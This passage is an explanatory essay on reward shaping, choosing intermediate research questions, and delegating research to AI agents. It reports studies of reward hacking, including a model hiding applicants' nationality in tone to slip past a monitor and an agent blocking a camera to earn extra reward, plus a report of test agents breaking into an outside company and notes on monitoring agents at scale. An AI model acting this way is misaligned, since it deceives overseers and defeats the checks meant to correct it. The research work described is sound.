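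For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. If γ is 1, riding 10 metres closer would earn 10, riding 10 metres away would lose 10, and a lap would earn nothing. If γ is below 1, the bicycle can earn rewards by standing still, but no more in total than by riding to the goal. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the bicycle is 100 metres from the goal, standing still earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step. Because later rewards count for less, these add up to only 100 even if it stands still forever. Riding to the goal earns the same 100 in extra rewards by any route, plus the reward for arriving.

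Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. A reward of 1 per lemma would have done no harm if only five trivial variants had been available, but the designer would have had to know that in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

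The theorem's rule would be hard to apply to scientists. Rewarding them for each publication is like giving a reward of 1 for each lemma. To follow the rule, an institution would also have to take credit back when a result stopped helping. Investigators who had earned credit for their seasonal figures on syphilis would have lost it when somebody else found the bacterium. That would be correct, since the figures were no longer helping, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

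The rule also rates the whole state of the work, rather than giving each lemma a fixed value. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a page on the online reference Arbital, warns that adding up the instrumental value of everything in a plan may count some value twice. This happened with the three lemmas, whose separate contributions added up to more than the whole plan was worth. If Φ were the value of the mathematician's position, proving A1 at the start would raise Φ from 37.5 to 74 and so earn 36.5. Proving A1 after B had given her the theorem would earn nothing.

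### A good estimate of progress

The theorem holds for any potential Φ, so it doesn't supply a good one. Even if Φ counted how many times the letter "e" occurs in a draft proof, the best policy would stay the same. But that Φ wouldn't help a program find the policy, and could mislead the program for a long time.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a program that receives these extra rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential Φ built into its estimates of how well each action will turn out. He proves that both revise their estimates in the same way throughout learning. A potential is therefore an initial opinion about which positions are promising, and experience then corrects it. A program that plays a game a million times can recover from a bad initial opinion, but researchers who attempt a problem once, and may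 wait 20 years to learn whether the answer was useful, have to rely almost entirely on theirs.

Ng and colleagues describe ways to build a potential from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals already reached. Distance works for a bicycle because the goal's location is known. Counting proved lemmas works for a mathematician if her outline of the proof is right, which she often can't know until she has finished. AlphaProof's value function also estimates the remaining distance, though the program learned it from earlier proofs. With a perfect estimate, one could choose every step by looking only one step ahead. But anyone with that estimate would already know how much each intermediate result was worth, so the problem of choosing among them would already be solved.

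The theorem also applies when the designer has chosen the wrong main reward. The best policy for earning that reward is still the best after shaping, so shaping can't prevent a program from earning the reward by unacceptable means.

### Means that a goal doesn't justify

The plan for finding out whether a microbe causes a disease includes asking whether healthy animals given the microbe fall ill. Giving it to healthy people would show more directly whether it causes the disease. On a significance graph, both versions of the question would inherit significance from the same source, because the graph shows why an answer would help but not who would be harmed in getting it.

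Kitcher argues that the search for significant truth can conflict with other things people value, and that judging research by significance alone would allow morally suspect projects. He therefore limits research by moral constraints as well as by goals. The participants in his ideal deliberation agree on these constraints separately from the list of outcomes they want. Every constraint rests on the claim that some way of doing research would violate the rights of a person or group.

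The arbitrator removes every option that breaks a constraint of this kind before comparing the rest. Suppose infecting people would lead to results worth 40, and using animals would lead to results worth 25. If violating someone's rights only subtracted 10 from an option's value, the arbitrator would choose to infect people, since 30 is more than 25. Under Kitcher's rule the arbitrator chooses the animals, and would do so even if infecting people led to results worth 4,000.

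People may disagree about the constraints. Some think animals have rights that rule out the other experiment too. Others may think that research, like war or politics, has its own morality, under which certain ordinary rights don't apply. Kitcher has the deliberators defend their views by appealing to principles and revise them in response to one another. If they still disagree, they compromise or vote, as they do with their list of goals. When a minority wants stricter limits than the majority, the group can spend more on a method that everybody accepts. For example, if a study without animals would cost an extra 5, the deliberators might pay that out of respect for the people who object, even though they voted to allow the use of animals.

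A list of constraints can rule out only the methods that somebody thought of and those that clearly resemble them. Investigators choose many methods later, when they find out what a subproblem requires, and they then have to judge whether the deliberators would have objected. AI systems can also find means that nobody authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that AI agents that broke into an outside company during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

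### Constraints from the larger plan

Some AI safety researchers argue that intermediate goals carry many constraints that nobody has to state. Imagine a geneticist who wants nothing except the result of one cross between fruit flies. She could use up the standard stock, spend the year's budget and leave the bottles unlabelled. If she instead wants the result because it would help explain heredity, she has good reasons not to, since other parts of the project also need flies and money. She doesn't know which experiments will come next, so she should leave the laboratory fit for many of them. Her colleagues are working on other parts of the project, so she also has a reason to work predictably and tell them what she is doing.

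On this view, turning an intermediate goal into a final one always loses something. A person told only "do this cross" has less guidance than one also told what the cross is for. This is a good reason to explain an intermediate question's place in the plan when assigning it.

These researchers then propose, more ambitiously, that an AI system might have only intermediate goals and no final goal. Projects with very different aims need many of the same things, such as money, space and working equipment. Someone who took care not to deprive others of these would stay out of the way of most projects without knowing what they were for. In Kitcher's terms, the system's graph would have no top-level question, and its work would have to get its significance from the people whose projects it respected.

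Critics reply that the geneticist and her colleagues all want to explain heredity. Her implicit constraints protect what the project needs, and it may not need everyone it affects. A plan to find the cause of a disease needs a working laboratory, but it could succeed even if the people on whom someone might test the microbe fell ill. Infecting them would be wrong because it would violate their rights, even if it made the whole plan go better. Implicit constraints can therefore keep researchers from damaging one another's work, but they don't replace Kitcher's moral limits.

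Defenders answer that nearly everyone needs certain resources, so respecting people's access to them would protect strangers too. This answer is less convincing when aims conflict. In warfare and law enforcement, people often pursue a goal by depriving an opponent of resources. Anyone powerful enough to do without others' cooperation would also have much less practical reason to leave them what they need.

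Another difficulty is that good plans sometimes obstruct everyone's work for a while. A director who closes the laboratory for a month to install better equipment hinders every current experiment. A strict rule against obstructing other parts of the project would forbid the closure, and a loose one would be easy to evade. One critic suggests checking doubtful steps with the person in charge instead. This allows the closure, but it needs someone who knows the goal and has time to answer. If many people act at once, that person also has to consider how their steps combine, which the implicit constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

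Prices might help keep intermediate goals tied to the goals they serve. If a bottle of flies is worth 3 to another experiment, the geneticist should pay 3 to use it, and will then take it only if it is worth more than that to her. With the right prices, she could ignore the rest of the project and still leave resources where they were most useful. Economists can prove that such prices exist under certain assumptions. But when what one person wants depends on what others have, as is often the case in research, prices may never settle, or may settle in more than one way. For example, when each method needed eight people, none of Kitcher's chemists wanted to build models unless several others did.

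### Approving steps without seeing the outcome

Asking somebody about each step is close to MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method of training AI systems that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They were most concerned with hacks that take several steps, because each step may look harmless to the overseer, the person or program that assigns the rewards.

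Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the sum of the present reward and all later ones:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

MONA adjusts each step to increase only

*r*₀ + *A*₀

where *A*₀ is the overseer's judgement of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

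In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The tests were an intermediate goal, since their purpose was to help produce a working program. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the tests covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed, and that score counted ten times as much as the rating.

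Suppose easy tests and thorough tests would both get a rating of 0.9, and the model's program would pass all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests earn a total of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and thorough ones 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the model gets 0.09 at the test-writing step either way, so it has no incentive to favour either kind.

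Over ten training runs with each method, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that did well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs. In the bicycle example, a reward for intermediate steps drew the learner away from the final goal, whereas here the reward for the final result worsened the intermediate step of writing tests.

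In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way got more decisions right than should have been possible without knowing nationality, yet the monitor almost never flagged its rewrites.

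The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. When it rewrote the application of a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, it described her debt as very low, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it stressed how little she had left over. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

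The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal instead. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The last environment was a grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Adding rewards by Ng and colleagues' rule would have left this as the best policy, whereas MONA is designed to change it. The experimenters based the approval on the expected results of an agent that behaved as the designers wanted, and the MONA agent trained with it pushed in one box. Agents that also took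 account of rewards further ahead learned to block the camera. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, it could look far enough ahead to do the task without looking so far that it learned to block the camera.

These are small, artificial tasks, and two of them have only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried auctions in which two agents could cooperate to keep prices low. Ordinary training didn't lead to stable cooperation, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

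### The cost of needing approval

MONA depends on the overseer's judgement staying separate from the results. In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of a model completed the task after each rewritten application, and approval depended on whether the copy's decision was correct. The hidden signal came back because the fixed copy also responded to the tone. Expert forecasters could cause the same problem. If they noticed the signal, they might correctly predict a high score for the rewritten version, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why it would score well.

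The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A MONA system can also gain by making a step look better to the overseer than it is. Hacks that take several steps also remain possible, since a step with high approval might happen to set one up. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training a system to look for such hacks.

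Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the results an expert could expect afterwards, a perfectly trained MONA system will do at least as well as the expert. With the best possible approval, it would do as well as any system could. In practice they expect it to earn less than a system with ordinary training, because it can't learn strategies whose value no overseer can foresee. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer asked beforehand to approve it would probably have refused. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could do too little harm to justify giving up such strategies.

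A research agency that funds only steps its reviewers can follow makes the same sacrifice. Its reviewers could have rejected the plan to infect healthy people, and in the nineteenth century few of them would have approved crossing peas.

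## Leaving the intermediate choices to a machine

People could approve only the goals and the moral limits and let a machine choose every question below those goals, whereas MONA requires people to approve every step. This arrangement would work only if the machine's choices did not depend on anyone's values, or if people could state all the relevant values beforehand.

### The case for delegating

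Kitcher's ideal deliberation already contains something like this arrangement, since the citizens leave it to experts to work out what would help with their goals. Whether a lemma shortens a proof or an experiment separates two hypotheses doesn't depend on what anybody wants. These are questions about means, so an expert can estimate the answers, act on the estimates and check them against the results. A program that made better estimates, even imperfect ones, could take over the experts' part, and the citizens would lose nothing because they never chose the subproblems.

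Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence that this can work. Anthropic regularly gives its Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. The goal and the measure of success stay the same, and Claude decides what to try. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

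A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 left more to the machine. A group of Claude agents had to find out how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People had decided in advance to score each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

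The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, however. People presumably wanted a method that would work on those models too, but the score measured success only in the experimental setting. A defender of delegation could reply that the fault was in the score, which people can correct before the next attempt. If people learn from each failure what their last statement of the goal left out, their statements should improve until very little is missing.

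### Choices that evidence doesn't settle

Brown (2020), in *Science and Moral Imagination*, gives a reason to doubt that people could ever finish making such corrections. His contingency argument concerns points in an inquiry where reasonable researchers could disagree about how to proceed, because nothing they know about the evidence at the time decisively favours one option. It has five steps:

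1. Scientific inquiry contains many of these points.
2. Researchers could make a deliberate choice at each one, even if they usually follow habit or convention.
3. The options may have different consequences for things people care about.
4. Anyone who makes a choice with such consequences should take them into account, which requires a value judgement.
5. Scientists therefore have a responsibility to make value judgements at these points.

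A team that wants to know whether a drug is safe could recruit healthy young volunteers or older patients with other illnesses. A trial with the volunteers would give a clear answer sooner, because fewer of them would have symptoms from other causes. The older patients are more like the people who will take the drug, but an unsafe drug would probably harm more of them. Both trials serve the stated goal, and the team can't decide which one to run from facts about the drug alone.

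Brown mainly argues against the view that only standards such as accuracy and simplicity should influence whether scientists accept a hypothesis. People who hold this view generally concede that other values will influence discovery, including the choice of what to investigate. Brown therefore has less to prove about the choice of intermediate questions than about the acceptance of hypotheses. The remaining dispute is whether the people who set the goals can supply all the values in advance.

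He adds that every action needs a practical reason, and that the merits of a hypothesis don't provide one by themselves. He compares this to choosing a knife. Sharpness is a good reason to choose a knife for chopping onions, but a letter opener doesn't need to be sharp, and a costume knife shouldn't be. Likewise, strong evidence for a hypothesis gives someone a reason to publish it only in light of some further purpose. This point helps the defender of delegation as well as Brown, because a person who delegates a choice need only state its purpose, just as someone asking for a knife need only add that it is for onions.

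### Whether a fuller statement would help

In principle, a full enough statement of goals and constraints would settle the choice between the two trials. Suppose the trial with volunteers would produce results worth 50 and an expected harm of 2, while the one with older patients would produce results worth 60 and an expected harm of 8. Subtracting the harm gives totals of 48 and 52, so the team should recruit the older patients. If people count harm to participants double, the totals become 46 and 44, and the team should recruit the volunteers. A machine given the weight for such harm could make the choice, and if two options had the same value it could pick either. A complete set of values might therefore settle Brown's choices where evidence and logic alone don't.

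It is hard to know what to include in the statement of goals. Brown observes that researchers generally can't tell from the form of a question whether it will affect people's values, and that finding out which values are relevant is part of making the judgement. As with Kitcher's moral constraints, nobody can list all the choices in advance. The people who write the goals could instead state general principles, such as avoiding harm to participants, but somebody would still have to recognize that a particular choice falls under the principle. If Dewey is right that people learn what an end is worth by finding out what it requires, some of the values won't be settled when the statement is written.

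A machine might get around this by predicting what people would say about each choice if they considered it. Its predictions could be quite good, and Kitcher's ideal requires much the same of human institutions. But nobody can find out how good the predictions are unless someone examines the choices.

People don't have to examine every intermediate choice. Brown accepts that research would come to a standstill if scientists reflected on all of them. He also points out that reflection itself has consequences, so his own argument sometimes recommends stopping. One can treat this as a value-of-information problem. Suppose a project involves 200 choices, and 10 of them matter to people. At each of those 10, the machine has an even chance of picking an option that people would reject, which would lose 50 units of value, so the expected loss is 25. Asking people about a choice prevents the loss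 but takes effort worth 1 unit. Asking about all 200 is therefore worth 10 × 25 − 200 = 50. If the machine instead flags 20 choices, including 8 of the important ones, asking about those 20 is worth 8 × 25 − 20 = 180. If the 20 include only 2 of the important ones, the result is 2 × 25 − 20 = 30, which is worse than asking about all 200.

So the machine can safely settle most choices if it can recognize the few it shouldn't settle, but it is hard to verify that it can. In the example where it flags 8 of the 10, the other 2 are among the 180 choices it didn't flag. People who checked a random sample of 20 of those 180 would miss both about four times in five.

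Anthropic already filters agents' actions on a very large scale, but to catch dangerous behaviour. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, and a monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people. Dangerous behaviour is probably easier to define than a research choice that somebody might object to. The number of blocked actions also doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through.

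Human researchers also make many of Brown's choices without noticing them, so it would be unfair to compare a machine with someone who reflects carefully on each one. But researchers in different laboratories have different habits, so one group may notice what another has overlooked. If thousands of agents run on the same model and share a habit, one agent is less likely to notice what another has overlooked.

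### Ranking, computing and acting

A system might estimate derived significance without being an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting. It could rank questions and let people choose among them. It could choose which calculation to do next, as Russell's Othello program did. Or it could act on its choice by running an experiment, spending money or giving people instructions.

Ranking doesn't require agency. A spreadsheet containing the arbitrator's formula could rank the options without trying to bring anything about. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building much more capable systems that also lack agency. Their Scientist AI would form theories to explain observations and assign probabilities to answers to questions, but would have no goals in the world.

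Such a system could help choose experiments without favoring any particular result. A researcher could ask it only for the probabilities that Lindley's rule requires, calculate each experiment's expected information gain, and decide what to run. Since information gain doesn't account for what people want, she would have to add the value of each outcome herself to estimate derived significance.

A forecaster can still influence the world through its forecasts. Suppose a system forecasts that a line of research will fail, and the research then fails because funders withdraw their money in response. If training rewards the system for correct forecasts, it could learn to make forecasts that make themselves come true. To reduce such risks, Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, or restricting people to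 counterfactual queries, such as whether the research would succeed if nobody had seen the forecast. They also hope that people could use a Scientist AI to help build still more capable systems safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that tools, by which he means systems that only compute answers for people, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents. Learning involves choosing which data to collect, which computations to perform and which experiments to run. A system that can make these choices and learn from the results should improve faster than one that has to work with whatever people give it.

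A learner who chooses which questions to ask can need far fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true. A learner who can always ask a yes-or-no question that divides the remaining hypotheses in half will find the true one in 10 questions. A learner who tests the hypotheses one at a time in a random order will need about 512 tests on average. The Robot Scientist's rule for choosing experiments had a similar advantage over choosing at random.

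But the first learner needs only a rule for dividing the list, and the robot chose from experiments that people had specified. Branwen's point about efficiency therefore supports letting a system choose its questions and computations in response to earlier results, which it can do even under tight limits on its actions. Some of his critics add that today's systems get most of their intelligence from training on fixed data, and that choosing training examples falls far short of full autonomy.

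His argument is more troubling for experiments that take place in the world. Suppose a project needs 10 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If each takes an hour and a person takes a day to approve it, the project takes 250 hours instead of 10. The person could approve the whole plan beforehand, but a plan that covers every sequence of yes-or-no results would contain up to 1,023 experiments. The person might instead approve a budget and a list of permitted methods, and let the system act within them. This would save nearly all the time, but somebody would have to write a list that covered the choices Brown is concerned about. A laboratory that required approval for each experiment might also fall behind one that didn't.

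Even a system that only gives advice might recommend that people let it act. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on an online forum, points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only her own resources, the tool is one of those resources. If it would run the laboratory better than anyone else, the best plan may well be to put it in charge, and the tool could reach this conclusion without any wish for power. A researcher could exclude such plans from the ranking, but she would then have to accept a plan that the system rated lower.

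### Two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when people supply a research question and leave the rest to an agent. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was built to handle. As in First Proof, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

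For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing credits, and web access. The papers' original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on changing data got a 1, both of which mean rejection.

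The agents impressed the authors by how well they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas. The agents failed mostly when early results were disappointing and they had to choose what to try next.

In the study of personas, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It settled on one after 5 hours because a quick test had gone fairly well, and ignored the other two. In the study of changing data, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

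Small tests can easily lead to this mistake. Suppose an agent has three true hypotheses and tests each with an experiment that would detect a real effect only 20 per cent of the time. If it drops each hypothesis after one failed test, it will drop all three about half the time. Both agents also began with their most ambitious idea, so as they rejected each hypothesis in turn, they were left with the least interesting. A human researcher might have repeated the test with more data, and the agents could have done the same, since both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

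Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' work throughout, and they mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked examples. But the experts singled out the serious faults, while the AI reviewers listed them among many small ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. The agents usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, and never started over with a different approach. They had the information but put their effort into the wrong part of it, which is a failure to weigh intermediate questions.

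Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. The agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset of the kind it needed, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. This time it spent its $3,000 in about two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

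Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail. The graders knew that AI systems had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in this kind of research. They plan further studies with newer models.

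In Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, by contrast, the agents received a score after every experiment showing how much of the gap remained, so they could see which intermediate questions were helping. The agents in the other studies had only a question and the instruction to write a paper good enough for the conference. The projects also differed in their subjects and in the number of agents, so the score may not explain the whole difference in results. But the contrast suggests that present systems can choose intermediate questions well when people have turned the goal into something a program can measure, and much less reliably when they have to judge for themselves what would count as progress.

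### Testing judgement directly

Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices with those of its own researchers at 129 points in research sessions from early 2026. At each point, the researcher took an unhelpful direction before later getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

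With 129 cases, chance could easily shift either figure by about 8 points, so Opus 4.5 did no better than a coin toss between the two suggestions. Mythos Preview probably did better than that, but only at moments Anthropic chose because the researcher had gone wrong, so it could still have worse judgement than the researchers overall. Suppose researchers choose badly at 100 of every 1,000 steps, and the model does better at 64 of those and worse at 36. If it also does worse at 5 per cent of the other 900 steps (45), and never better, it will be worse at 81 steps and better at 64.

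The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's own idea, but had to guess the outcome of the model's because nobody had tried it. A stronger test would be to carry out both suggestions at randomly chosen moments and have people assess the results without knowing whose suggestion led to which. Anthropic acknowledges that its test doesn't compare human and machine judgement on equal terms, and regards the improvement as an early signal.

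Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak at the last two. Anthropic adds that the human advantage might not slow AI research much, because most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But there are often several reasonable fixes, and choosing among them is the kind of choice that concerns Brown.

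### How the companies measure themselves

AI companies' reports suggest that their agents mostly choose questions within tasks that people have set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

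OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because the company measured how much text the agents produced. An agent that switches approaches can record the decision in a sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to carry it out.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an index that measures how much of the work its AI does, using a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at this level would identify a problem, work out what to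 do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Even when Claude leads, at level 4, a person still gives the instruction. How much Claude chooses depends on how general that instruction is. If asked to find out why a training run keeps crashing, it has many intermediate questions to choose, but rerunning an experiment with a different setting leaves it hardly any.

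The figure also depends on how Anthropic divides up its work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. If a whole project counted as one task, it might get a lower level than most of its parts, because a person decided how the parts fit together. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

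Outsiders rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases for evidence about automated AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly from tests of what AI systems can do, may not reflect how much research companies have actually automated. They propose tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

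Outsiders who are allowed to see a company's records may not be able to tell the public what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed.
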